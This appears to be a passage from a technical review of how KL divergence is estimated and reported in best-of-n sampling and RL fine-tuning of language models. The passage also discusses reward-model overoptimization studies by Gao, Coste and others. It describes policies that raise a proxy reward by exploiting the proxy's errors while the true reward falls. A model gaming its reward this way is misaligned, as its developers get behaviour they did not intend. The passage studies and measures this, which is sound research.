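Beirami and colleagues bound the error by 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent draws from the base policy are identical. Since n draws contain n(n − 1)/2 pairs, this is four times the expected number of matching pairs. The probability of a match is at most δ, the probability of the most likely response, so the error is small when n² · δ is well below 1. For n = 1,000, the most likely response must have a probability far below one in a million. Long answers easily meet this condition. If the model gave each of 100 tokens a probability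 of one-half, the whole response would have a probability of about 10^(−30).

This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. With 1,000 equally likely responses and n = 100, the bound allows an error of up to 20 nats, more than the formula's value, while the actual error is 0.0004 nats. For these 1,000 responses, the error becomes noticeable only when n approaches 1,000.

Once n is much larger than 1/ε, where ε is the base policy's probability of the highest-scoring response, the formula's error grows like ln(n · ε), without limit. In the two-response model at n = 1,000, ln(n · ε) is ln 500, or 6.2 nats, and the actual error is 5.2 nats. The error depends on a response's rank as well as its probability, because a common response near the bottom of the ranking is rarely selected when n is large.

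KL can also rise in steps, which a formula in n alone cannot reproduce. Beirami and colleagues construct a model with five responses, the best of which has a probability of one in 10,000, while the other four are equally likely. As n increases, best-of-n soon picks the best of the four common responses almost every time, with a KL of about 1.4 nats. The KL stays near that value until n approaches 10,000 and the rare response begins to appear, then climbs toward 9.2 nats.

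### Tests on a language model

To see whether the error matters for a real model, Beirami and colleagues sampled from Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters at temperature 1. They hand-picked four prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. Two call for open-ended answers (the function of a computer motherboard, and three tips for staying healthy), and two leave little room for variation ("What is the capital of France?", and turning a sentence about tomorrow's rain into a yes-or-no question). They ran best-of-n with two simple rewards, the response's log probability under the base model and its negative length, which favours short answers.

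For two of the prompts, including the one about France, the base model gave the highest-scoring response a large probability, and the formula was already loose at about n = 20. These tests compared the formula with a tighter upper bound that uses the probability of the best of 100 sampled responses.

The tests show that the problem occurs in practice, but they use only four cherry-picked prompts, so they don't show how large it is on an average prompt. The rewards used also tend to make the error large. If the reward is the response's own log probability, the highest-scoring response is the most probable one, which is the worst case for the formula. A learned reward model may give its highest score to a longer or less common phrasing, and the error would then be smaller at the same n.

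### An estimate from the returned response

Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that takes account of repeats. It starts with an ordinary best-of-n run on a prompt. The next step is to compute the base policy's probability of the returned response, ε, by multiplying its token probabilities. The estimate of KL is then

d_n(ε) = (1 − ε)^n · [ln n + (n − 1) · ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)^n] · ln{[1 − (1 − ε)^n]/ε}

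The final step is to average this over repeated runs and over prompts.

The calculation in effect places the returned response at the top of the ranking, where it covers the percentiles from 1 − ε to 1. The first part of the expression is what the standard derivation gives for everything below that response, and the second part is the response's exact contribution to the KL. When ε is tiny, the expression reduces to ln n − (n − 1)/n. In the two-response model at n = 10, the full expression gives 0.687, and the true value is 0.685.

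The method needs the base policy's token probabilities, computed under the same temperature and other sampling settings as the draws, so it doesn't work with a service that returns only text. It doesn't need a second trained model. For long responses, a computer rounds 1 − ε to 1 and the expression breaks down, but the plain formula is accurate in that case.

Each reading lies between zero and the formula's value, so replacing the formula with the estimate can only lower the reported KL. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimate is still never below the true KL on average. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical cases. They do prove it for a simpler expression, ln{[1 − (1 − ε)^n]/ε}, but that expression is nearly a nat too high when repeats are rare, so it is useful mainly for short answers.

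Single readings can vary widely. In the bridge case at n = 10, a run that returns the correct year gives 1.38 nats, "I do not know" gives 1.09 and "I am not sure" gives 0.51. The average is 1.14, between the true KL of 0.89 and the formula's 1.40. Most of the average's excess over the true KL arises because the last two answers have tied scores, while the derivation assumes distinct scores. If "I do not know" scored slightly higher than "I am not sure", the true KL would be 1.24 and the average reading would be within 0.04 of it.

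Beirami and colleagues note that the standard deviation of a reading is at most ln n. Averaging reduces the standard deviation only with the square root of the number of runs, so guaranteeing a standard deviation below a target s takes about (ln n/s)² runs. Their conclusion that a number of runs proportional to ln n · ln(1/s) is enough therefore does not follow. A slightly tighter limit is half the formula's value, since no quantity confined to a range can have a standard deviation above half its width. At n = 100, guaranteeing a standard deviation of 0.1 nats then takes about 330 runs, or 33,000 responses. This is practical for a study that needs only the average KL, which can use one run on each of 330 prompts. Measuring each prompt's KL separately takes many more responses.

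### Sampling until a response is good enough

An alternative to best-of-n sampling is to redraw until a response reaches a threshold score. The KL is then exactly −ln w, where w is the fraction of the base policy's responses that reach the threshold, even if responses repeat or scores tie. However, w varies from prompt to prompt and isn't known in advance.

Beirami and colleagues show that the number of attempts is enough to estimate −ln w, where w is the probability that a response is acceptable. If the first acceptable response arrives on attempt M, the estimate is the harmonic sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1), or zero if the first attempt succeeds. Its average is exactly −ln w. For example, if half of all responses are acceptable, the estimate is 0 in half of the runs, 1 in a quarter, 1.5 in an eighth and so on, which averages ln 2, or about 0.69. The more obvious estimate, ln M, would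 average only 0.51.

This estimator needs only a count, not the model's probabilities, so it works with any text generator. An estimate from a single count has a standard deviation that approaches about 1.3 nats as the threshold gets stricter. Averaging one run on each of 170 prompts reduces the standard deviation to about 0.1 nats.

### Which way the bias pushes a comparison

Overstating KL moves the best-of-n points too far to the right on a plot of reward against KL without changing their measured rewards, so best-of-n seems to need more KL for the same gain than it does. Beirami and colleagues therefore call the published best-of-n curves that use the formula, including those of Gao and colleagues, conservative. Correcting the KL strengthens the finding that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same proxy reward.

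The formula overstates KL most for short or factual answers and for large n, so it stretches the KL axis unevenly. If a quarter of the prompts in a test set behave like the two-response model and the rest have long, varied answers, the formula overstates the average KL by 15 percent at n = 10 and by 28 percent at n = 1,000.

Moving the gold reward curve to the left makes both its rise and its fall steeper. Best-of-n then improves faster per nat than the published plots suggest, but it also peaks at a lower KL. Beyond the peak, it does worse at a given KL than those plots suggest.

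The bias can also change direction if a study calculates the win rate instead of measuring it. In the two-response model, best-of-n approaches a true win rate of 75 percent at a KL of 0.69 nats. The standard formulas for win rate, n/(n + 1), and KL give 81 percent at the same KL. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that these formulas together always give an upper bound on what best-of-n achieves. A curve with a measured win rate and a calculated KL therefore understates best-of-n, but the curve probably overstates it if both are calculated.

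Counting repeated responses is an easy way to check the formula. If a batch of N responses to one prompt contains R identical pairs, n draws will contain about R · n(n − 1)/[N(N − 1)] identical pairs, and the formula's error is at most about four times that number. Finding no repeats in the batch is good evidence of a small error only when n is well below N.

### Scores for every n from one batch

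The vertical axis also requires an estimate of the mean gold reward of best-of-n at each n. Running best-of-n many times and averaging would work, but each run uses n responses, and the runs for one n can't be reused for another. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI system that answers questions by searching the web, gives a method in its appendix that needs fewer responses.

The method draws N responses to a prompt, with N at least as large as the largest n of interest, and sorts them by proxy reward from worst to best. Any n of these responses could have been a best-of-n run, so the estimate averages over all possible subsets of size n. This does not require listing the subsets. The response at rank i is the best of a subset when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it. Writing C(m, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from m, the estimate is

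sum over i from n to N of [C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n)] · (gold reward of the response at rank i)

With four responses and n = 2, there are six pairs. The response at rank 2 is the best of one pair, rank 3 of two and rank 4 of three, so their weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Each subset is a valid best-of-n run, and its expected gold reward is the quantity being estimated, so the average over subsets is unbiased even though they overlap.

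Most of the saving in responses comes from reusing the same batch for every n from 1 to N. At any single large n, the method is only about as precise as separate runs with twice as many responses. When n equals N, all the weight falls on one response, so the estimates at the largest n are the noisiest part of a curve unless N is well above that n or the study averages over many prompts. Gao and colleagues used this method for both gold and proxy scores.

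In *WebGPT*, the judge was a second reward model trained on a separate portion of the human comparisons. Its predictions matched human preferences well up to n = 64. According to the appendix, they would be too optimistic for large enough n, because selection would also start to exploit the second model's errors. The subset average avoids wasting samples, but it does not correct errors in the judge.

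### How far best-of-n can reach

KL grows with the logarithm of n, so each extra nat requires about 2.7 times as many draws. Even best-of-60,000 reaches only about 10 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the functional form of their best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then ran best-of-60,000 to test it on unseen KLs.

Matching the 19 nats of the most strongly optimized PPO policy in the 2020 summarization study would take best-of-n nearly half a billion samples per prompt. For this reason, OpenAI's 2022 post describes best-of-n as suitable only for small amounts of optimization. The post also reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Comparisons of the two methods at equal KL therefore cover only the lower part of the range that reinforcement learning can reach.

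The range of KL that best-of-n can reach is even narrower on prompts with short answers. If the base policy gives the highest-scoring response a probability of one-half, the KL of best-of-n cannot exceed 0.69 nats, however many samples it draws. A trained policy can exceed this limit by putting more probability on responses that the base policy rarely generates.

Selecting in stages can reach a larger KL. Blockwise best-of-n draws n candidates for the next block of tokens, keeps the best, and repeats until the response is complete. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL is at most (ln n − (n − 1)/n) times the expected number of blocks. With ten candidates and eight blocks, this allows up to 11.2 nats while generating roughly as many tokens as best-of-10. Candidate blocks are much more likely to be identical than full responses are, so the true KL can fall well below this limit. The method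 also needs a reward model that can score unfinished text.

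## Estimating the KL of a trained model

Training changes the probability of every response a model could write, and the resulting KL can't be calculated from the training settings. An exact calculation would require summing over all possible responses, which is impossible, so researchers estimate KL from samples. The standard estimate is simple and correct on average, but many published values come from variants that measure a different quantity.

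### The standard estimate

To estimate the KL divergence, we sample responses to many prompts from the trained model. For each token in a response, we take the logarithm of the trained model's probability divided by the base model's, then sum these log ratios over the response. The estimate is the average of these sums over responses and prompts. Suppose the trained model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, and the base model gives them 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The log ratios are 0.41, 0 and 0.69, so the sum for this answer is 1.10 nats.

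The estimate is unbiased because KL is defined as the average log density ratio over the trained model's own responses, but it is noisy. In the toy bridge example, the tilted policy's KL is 0.63 nats, but the log ratio of a sampled response is −0.69 nats 45 percent of the time and 1.70 nats otherwise, with a standard deviation of 1.19. The average over a small batch can therefore be negative, even though KL never is.

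If proxy scores are normally distributed and the policy is an exponential tilt, the log ratio is also normally distributed, with mean K (the KL) and variance 2K. The standard deviation of the log ratio for one response is then √(2K), so the noise is largest relative to the KL when the policy is close to the base policy. The standard deviation is 20 times the KL at 0.005 nats and 45 percent of it at 10 nats. Estimating the KL with a standard deviation of 10 percent of its value takes about 200/K responses, or 40,000 at 0.005 nats and 20 at 10 nats.

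Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, measured the noise in KL estimates for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, after training it with DPO to write positive movie reviews. They gave it the opening words of 512 reviews and sampled 4,000 continuations of each. The KL was 6.76 nats. An estimate from one response to each of the 512 prompts had a standard deviation of 0.16 nats, which implies about 3.6 nats for a single response. The normal approximation predicts 3.7.

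### Estimators with less noise

*Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) proposes two alternatives to the plain log ratio and compares all three on pairs of normal distributions with known KL. In the table, ρ is the base policy's probability of a sampled response divided by the trained policy's, which is the inverse of the density ratio. Bias and standard deviation are for an estimate from one sample, as multiples of the true KL.

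| Estimator | Reading | Bias at 0.005 nats | Standard deviation at 0.005 nats | Bias at 0.5 nats | Standard deviation at 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log ratio | −ln ρ | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Half-square | ½(ln ρ)² | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| Corrected log ratio | (ρ − 1) − ln ρ | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

The corrected estimator adds ρ − 1 to −ln ρ, which leaves the mean unchanged because ρ averages exactly 1 over the trained policy's responses. The added term tends to rise when −ln ρ falls, which cancels much of the noise. The value for each response is never negative, because ln ρ never exceeds ρ − 1.

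These advantages disappear at the KLs common in overoptimization studies, at least for whole responses. For normal distributions, the half-square estimator averages K + K²/2, so it would estimate a true KL of 10 nats as 60 on average. The corrected estimator stays unbiased in theory, but its standard deviation grows like e^K, to about 22,000 nats at a KL of 10. Its average depends on responses that are likely under the base policy but that the trained policy almost never writes. Without them, ρ is close to zero and the estimate is about one nat too low.

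Amini and colleagues found both problems in their movie-review model. The corrected estimator gave 6.28 nats instead of 6.76, and its standard deviation with one response per prompt was 2.54 instead of 0.16. They attribute the bias to numerical instability, but missing rare samples would also lower the average. When they tuned the size of the correction to minimize the noise, it did no better than the plain estimate.

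Applying the correction to each token separately avoids the problem, because the KL per token is usually small enough for Schulman's estimators to work well.

Amini and colleagues reduce the noise in the plain estimate with a standard statistical technique called Rao–Blackwellization. At each position in a sampled response, their estimator calculates the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary, then adds up these values. The result is unbiased, never negative and never noisier than the plain estimate. On the movie-review model, it reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, about as much as doubling the number of responses would. Some noise remains because the text before each position is still a random sample. The extra computation is small, but the method needs both models' full next-token probabilities, which many commercial services do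 not provide.

### KL values from training logs

Reinforcement-learning software usually reports a KL during training, but this figure is less reliable than one from fresh samples because training often reuses responses from a slightly older version of the policy for efficiency. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) notes that KL is difficult to estimate without samples from the policy itself.

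The exact remedy is to multiply each log ratio by the current policy's probability of the response divided by the older policy's. For a long response, this weight is a product of hundreds of token ratios, so it varies widely. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), implementations therefore use token-level weights, and GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, omits the weight. The logged KL is then an approximation that becomes less accurate as the policy moves further from the one that generated the responses.

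Researchers may also choose an estimator for training because it is stable rather than accurate. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), on models that generate text by gradually filling in a whole passage, recommends the half-square estimator because the exponential in the corrected estimator magnified instability over whole responses in its experiments. That may be good advice for training, but a half-square estimate of 60 nats could correspond to a true KL of 10 nats. Researchers can avoid these problems by saving the model and estimating its KL from new samples.

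### Response length and per-token averages

KL adds up over tokens, so it depends heavily on response length. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token response has a KL of 10 nats and a 1,000-token response has 50. Best-of-n would need about 10²² samples to reach 50 nats. Two trained models with different response lengths can therefore have the same KL per token from their base models but very different total KLs, which is the quantity usually plotted.

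The theoretical limits on reward and the best-of-n formula both use KL per response, so a per-token average cannot be plotted on the same axis as either. For example, best-of-10 has a KL of 1.40 nats per response, which is 0.007 nats per token for 200-token answers.

Per-token averages also don't show changes in length. If training doubles the average response from 200 to 400 tokens while the KL per token stays at 0.05 nats, the total KL doubles from 10 to 20 nats. There are also two ways to compute the per-token average, and they can give different results. Suppose one response has 100 tokens and a log ratio of 10 nats, and another has 900 tokens and a log ratio of 18 nats. Averaging the two per-token figures gives 0.06 nats, while dividing the total log ratio by the total number of tokens gives 0.028. The estimated KL per response is the mean of the two log ratios, 14 nats.

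If an experiment stops generation after 128 tokens, the measured KL covers only those tokens and can't be higher than the KL of the complete responses. The sum over tokens should include the token that ends a response, because a model can change the length of its responses by changing that token's probability.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, the best-of-n runs stop at n = 12,500, or a KL of 8.4 nats by the formula, while the PPO plots extend to 150 nats. According to a caption, the scales differ because of differences in the algorithms and in how KL is calculated, but a reader can't tell how much of the gap comes from each.

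### Sampling settings and prompts

The estimate depends on whether the sampling temperature applies to the samples, the probabilities or both. The table shows this for the tilted policy in the bridge example, treating each answer as a single token.

| Sampling and probability settings | Result in nats |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1 throughout | 0.63 |
| Samples at 0.7, both policies' probabilities at 1 | 0.83 |
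| Samples and trained policy's probabilities at 0.7, base policy's at 1 | 0.85 |
| Temperature 0.7 throughout | 1.22 |

The model's weights are the same in every row. Three of the values are true KLs between different pairs of distributions. The 0.83 combines samples from one distribution with probabilities from another, so it is not a KL between any two policies. This mistake is easy to make, since software may generate text at the user's chosen temperature and then score it at the default of 1.

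Top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, can make the KL between the trained and base models' samplers infinite. This happens if the trained model produces a token that the base model's sampler would have discarded. Using the full probabilities gives a finite number, but it is not the KL between the distributions that users sample from.

The estimate also depends on the choice of prompts. If training moves a model by 10 nats on requests for advice and hardly at all on factual questions, its KL is 10 nats on a test set of advice requests but about 5 on an even mixture of the two. Comparing two methods therefore requires measuring both on the same prompts. For a fixed total number of responses, sampling one response to each of many prompts gives a more precise average than sampling many responses to each of a few prompts.

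### Measuring on the data set's responses

Direct preference training does not need to sample from the model. It already computes the trained and reference models' probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses in the data, so averaging the log ratio over the preferred responses requires no further model evaluations. This average is not the trained model's KL from the reference model, because the preferred responses did not come from the trained model.

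*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) explains that the average log ratio is instead approximately −KL(π₀ ‖ π), the negative of the divergence in the reverse direction. This is because developers usually fine-tune the base model on the preferred responses before preference training, so those responses resemble samples from the base policy. The average starts at zero and becomes more negative as the model moves away from the base policy, so the paper reverses its sign before taking the square root and plots the result separately as "forward KL".

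The approximation depends on how well the base model matches the data. For any distribution D of responses, an exact identity holds:

average over D of ln [π(y) / π₀(y)] = KL(D ‖ π₀) − KL(D ‖ π)

The average therefore measures how much closer the trained model is to the data than the base model was. It is positive if training brought the model closer, negative if training took it further away, and can be zero even if the model has changed a great deal. The table applies this to the tilted and reworded policies in the bridge example.

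| Source of the responses | Average log ratio, tilted policy | Average log ratio, reworded policy |
|---|---|---|
| The trained policy itself (KL) | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| The base policy | −0.45 | −0.84 |
| A data set that always gives the correct year | 1.70 | 0 |

Some papers nevertheless plot a KL measured on preferred responses. *SimPO* (2024) introduces a preference-training method that does not use the base model in its loss, and compares it with DPO. The paper plots KL "on the winning responses from a held-out set" for different values of β. The KL falls as β rises for both methods, more steeply for DPO. With a base model built from Mistral 7B, a smaller β gave a better win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of instruction following, despite the higher KL. The paper describes SimPO's KL as "reasonably small", although nothing in the method holds the model near its starting point.

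The plot is good evidence that β affects how far each method moves the model, but weaker evidence that SimPO stays close to the base model. The reworded policy in the table has an estimated KL of zero on correct answers because it changes only other responses. A real model could likewise change what it writes while leaving the preferred responses about as probable as before.

*Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) plots the same quantity for DPO and three variants during training. Training on lightly edited versions of the rejected responses, in place of the original preferred ones, produced a larger KL, which the paper interprets as more efficient, "sharp" training. But if the held-out responses were original preferred responses from the dataset, training toward the edited ones could make the originals less likely, so the measured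 change would depend partly on the new training target. Jiang's doctoral thesis, *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), includes the plot again.

Calculating the exact next-token KL at each position in a preferred response only partly solves the problem. This KL is never negative and has the usual direction at each token, but it measures how the trained model would continue text it did not write. If the model would rarely have written that text, the result is weak evidence about the model's own responses. Amini and colleagues show that the standard procedure is practical after DPO by sampling from their DPO-trained model as they would from any other.

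### Reweighting a finite pool

In principle, KL in the usual direction, KL(π ‖ π₀), can be estimated from the base policy's responses. Schulman's estimator averages R ln R − (R − 1) over these responses, where R is a response's density ratio. In practice this works only for small KLs. Suppose a policy puts all its probability on a set of responses that the base policy produces once in 22,000 samples, which is a KL of 10 nats. About 69 percent of pools of 8,192 base responses would contain none of them.

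In their test of exponential tilting, Aouad and colleagues instead treated each reweighted pool as the optimized policy itself. Since the N responses in a pool originally have equal weight, the KL is

KL of the weighted pool = ln N + sum over responses of (weight · ln weight)

The second term is never positive, so the KL cannot exceed ln N, which it reaches when one response has all the weight. For their pools of 8,192 responses, the limit is 9.0 nats. Strengthening the tilt would increase the true policy's KL without limit if scores are normally distributed, but the KL computed from the pool would level off at 9.0 nats.

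Values just below the limit are also unreliable, because they depend on very few responses. The effective number of responses that share the weight is N·e^(−KL), which in a pool of 8,192 is about 55 at 5 nats but fewer than 3 at 8 nats. A gold reward calculated at 8 nats is therefore close to the score of a few lucky samples on each prompt, though averaging over many prompts reduces the noise.

A KL estimate from a weighted pool of N responses cannot exceed ln N, so it understates the KL of any policy whose true KL is larger. The best-of-n formula overstates KL when responses repeat. A plot that uses the formula for best-of-n and a weighted pool for tilting could therefore have errors in opposite directions.

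### What a paper should report with a KL value

Readers can compare two papers' KL values only if each paper states:

- which model is the base policy, and whether KL is relative to the fine-tuned model or an earlier one
- where the responses came from: the final trained model, an older checkpoint, the base model or a data set
- which policy's probability is in the numerator of the log ratio
- whether the value is a sum per response or an average per token, how the paper computed any average, and the mean response length at each point on the curve
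- the maximum response length, and whether the sum includes the end token
- the temperature and any top-p limit for sampling, and whether the same settings apply to both models' probabilities
- the prompt set, and the number of prompts and responses per prompt
- the estimator and its standard error
- for best-of-n, the value of n and whether the KL comes from the formula or from an estimate that accounts for repeated responses
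- for a weighted pool, the number of responses per prompt

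## How policy-gradient training spends KL

Policy-gradient training uses much more KL than best-of-n to reach the same reward, and it also moves further from the base policy before the gold reward begins to fall. The main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues on models from the GPT-3 era. Aouad and colleagues followed its design in 2026 with newer models but did not train any policies.

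### The 2022 experiment

The base policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained on human-written example answers. The prompts were varied instructions from the data used for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. Gao and colleagues labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking as preferred whichever response the 6-billion-parameter gold model scored higher, so the labels contained no random errors. They kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained the proxies on the other 90,000. They discarded two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters because these did little better than chance.

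"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" optimized each proxy reward model with PPO and with best-of-n. PPO ran mostly on default settings, without a KL penalty except in one separate test. The paper then shifted all scores so that the base policy averaged zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold reward of 1 is therefore roughly one standard deviation better than a typical base response.

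### Two curves and their peaks

Different formulas fit the gold reward for the two methods:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d)

Here d is the square root of KL, and α and β are coefficients fitted separately for each method. This β is unrelated to the β in direct preference training. Each curve rises to a peak and then falls, and setting its slope to zero gives the peak's location.

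| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL at the peak | α²/(4β²) | e^(2α/β − 2) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at twice the peak distance | 0 | 61% of the peak |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | 2 times the peak distance | 2.7 times the peak distance |

A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the highest gold score for best-of-n, but that is the distance at which the peak occurs.

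The best-of-n formula has stronger support because it predicted the results of the best-of-60,000 run in advance. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could only fit the curve to the low-KL part of their data and check it against the rest. The reinforcement learning formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to the base policy. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) fixes the slope but made the predictions at high KL much worse. They also tried subtracting a power of d instead of a logarithm, but the best fits used a very small power, which is nearly the same as the logarithm.

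β falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning α hardly depends on proxy size, so β alone describes the improvement from a larger proxy. The peak depends exponentially on α/β, so small changes in β have a large effect on it. If α/β is 2, the gold reward peaks at 7.4 nats. Cutting β by a tenth moves the peak to 11.5 nats and makes it 12 percent higher.

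Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients with two kinds of proxy error. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise that happens to be high. The fraction of the proxy gain that is real equals the variance of the gold reward divided by the total variance, so half of the gain is real when the noise varies as much as the gold reward. They attribute the difference between the initial slopes of the proxy and gold curves to this effect. Noise of this kind slows the growth of the gold reward but cannot make it fall. They therefore attribute most of the fall, and most of β, to proxies that fail on responses unlike their training data.

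KL worked well as a measure within one method. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 6-billion-parameter policy, which started from a higher gold reward than the smaller policy and gained less. Its gold reward still peaked at almost the same KL, and the difference between proxy and gold reward was also about the same. They tried only these two sizes, so the pattern could change for much larger policies.

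### Why reinforcement learning uses more KL

The fitted gold curves for reinforcement learning and best-of-n have different shapes, so no single factor converts KL between the two methods. If reinforcement learning needed, say, five times as much KL as best-of-n for every effect, its curve would have the same formula with different coefficients, and it would lose its entire gain at twice the distance at which it peaks. The fitted curve for reinforcement learning keeps 61 percent of its peak gain there, so a factor that aligns the two peaks will misalign the declines.

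#### Steps that add up

The KL of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n. PPO starts each update from the policy left by the previous one, and Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. This happens when successive steps point in a similar direction, because the distance d, which is the square root of KL, then grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the steps pointed in unrelated directions, KL would grow only in proportion to their number.

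Quadratic growth explains how reinforcement learning reaches KLs that best-of-n can't, but not why it gains less reward per nat. When scores are normally distributed, the gain from exponential tilting is proportional to its strength b, and the KL is proportional to b². If b rose by the same amount at every step, KL would grow quadratically and the policy would still get the most reward possible at each KL. The lower reward per nat must therefore come from the direction of the steps.

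Because distance is additive, it can be used to estimate the effect of collecting new human data and retraining the reward model during a run. If developers divide the run into k stages, each covering a distance of d/k with a new proxy, the total gold reward is d · (α − β · ln d + β · ln k). The peak is then k times higher and k times further away than without retraining. Gao and colleagues derive this formula by assuming that α and β stay the same at every stage, and they expect it to fail once the stages become very short.

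#### Changes that the reward ignores

Best-of-n doesn't change the relative probabilities of equally scored responses, but policy-gradient training changes weights that the model uses for every token of every response. Suppose a high-scoring answer in one batch happens to begin with "Certainly". Making this answer more probable will also make "Certainly" more probable in other answers, even if the word doesn't affect the reward. The next batch comes from the changed model and contains more answers that begin with it, so an accidental preference can persist or grow.

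Gao and colleagues didn't measure how much of PPO's KL came from changes unrelated to the reward, so the shared-weights explanation is plausible but an inference.

Losing variety can also use a lot of KL. Suppose a trained model settles on one 200-token answer to each prompt, and the base policy gives its tokens a typical probability of one-half. The KL is then 200 · ln 2, or 139 nats, although the answer may score only slightly better than many others the model no longer writes.

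#### A worked example

A hypothetical training run ends at a KL of 20 nats from the base policy, with a mean proxy reward 2.5 standard deviations above the base policy's. If the base policy's scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation on every prompt, exponential tilting could reach this reward at a KL of 2.5²/2, or about 3.1 nats. Best-of-100 sampling would reach about the same reward at 3.6 nats. The run's excess over exponential tilting is therefore about 16.9 nats.

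The chain rule helps explain the excess by splitting the total KL into the KL between the score distributions and the KL among responses with the same score. Suppose the trained model's scores are also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 1. The KL between the two score distributions is then 3.3 nats. The remaining 16.7 nats come from changes among responses with the same score, such as different wording, formatting or topics.

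An ideal policy could have gained 6.3 standard deviations with 20 nats, so the run achieved 40 percent of the possible gain. An ideal policy could have made the same gain with 16 percent of the KL, which is 0.40 squared. If the proxy reward keeps rising in a straight line against d, both percentages will stay the same as training continues. Gao and colleagues observed roughly straight lines at high KL for both methods, although they found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

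### What a KL penalty changes

For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, the ideal policy under a penalty coefficient of c has a KL of 1/(2c²). A coefficient of 0.2 gives 12.5 nats, 0.1 gives 50 and 0.01 gives 5,000. The normal approximation is meaningless at thousands of nats, but the calculation shows that a small penalty won't stop a run at any KL of practical interest and can only influence how the policy gets there.

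Gao and colleagues tested several KL penalty coefficients with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. As expected, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL, since it discourages changes that earn no reward, but it didn't change the gold reward. With a penalty, the gold reward levelled off earlier in training, at a point on the curve that an unpenalized run also passes through, which they compare to early stopping. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, they left it out of their other experiments.

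At equal KL, the penalty raised the proxy reward but brought no measurable gain in gold reward. This complicates the idea that excess KL is merely wasted, because replacing neutral changes with useful ones should have raised the gold reward too. Either the policy got the extra proxy reward by exploiting errors in the proxy, or some of the changes the penalty discouraged had been helping the gold reward without affecting the proxy. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

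Gao and colleagues warn that the finding may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how far each update moves from a recent version of the policy, which slows the growth of KL from the base policy. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and Gao and colleagues don't know why.

#### A test with open models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste, Anwar and colleagues, repeated the design in 2023 with publicly available models. The policy was a Pythia language model with 1.4 billion parameters. The proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model of human preferences supplied the gold reward. In some experiments they flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. They report qualitatively reproducing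 the 2022 curves.

Best-of-n again covered a much smaller range of KL than PPO because it takes so much compute. Generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100 GPU. PPO ran for 3,000 steps.

With a single reward model and noisy labels, Coste and colleagues had to raise the KL penalty coefficient to 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization in PPO, which considerably reduced the final gold reward. They then replaced the single reward model with five, trained on the same data from different random seeds. One version used the lowest of the five scores as the reward, and another subtracted a multiple of the scores' variance from their average. With either version, a coefficient of 0.01 prevented overoptimization without a notable loss of gold reward.

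These results fit the 2022 finding but don't test it directly. Coste and colleagues mainly compare gold reward after a fixed number of steps, whereas the early-stopping claim is about gold reward at equal KL. A penalty can improve the final result of a run that would otherwise go too far, even if it doesn't raise gold reward at any given KL. The success of the ensembles suggests that the choice of responses matters more than the total distance. A cautious ensemble gives less reward to responses on which its members disagree, which reduces the incentive to spend KL on them.

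### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Best-of-n and PPO aim for different distributions, and only PPO has to learn its distribution by changing weights. The result of Yang and colleagues suggests that the difference in targets is small for long responses, and models trained to imitate best-of-n have the same target as best-of-n. By the standard formula, a perfect imitator of best-of-8 would have a KL of 1.20 nats from the base policy, so any further KL at the same reward comes from training.

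#### Best-of-n as a reinforcement-learning problem

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) show in *BOND* that the best-of-n distribution is the exact solution of a KL-penalized problem. If repeated responses are rare, best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at percentile v by n · v^(n−1). This is an exponential tilt with reward ln v and penalty coefficient 1/(n − 1), which is about 0.14 for n = 8.

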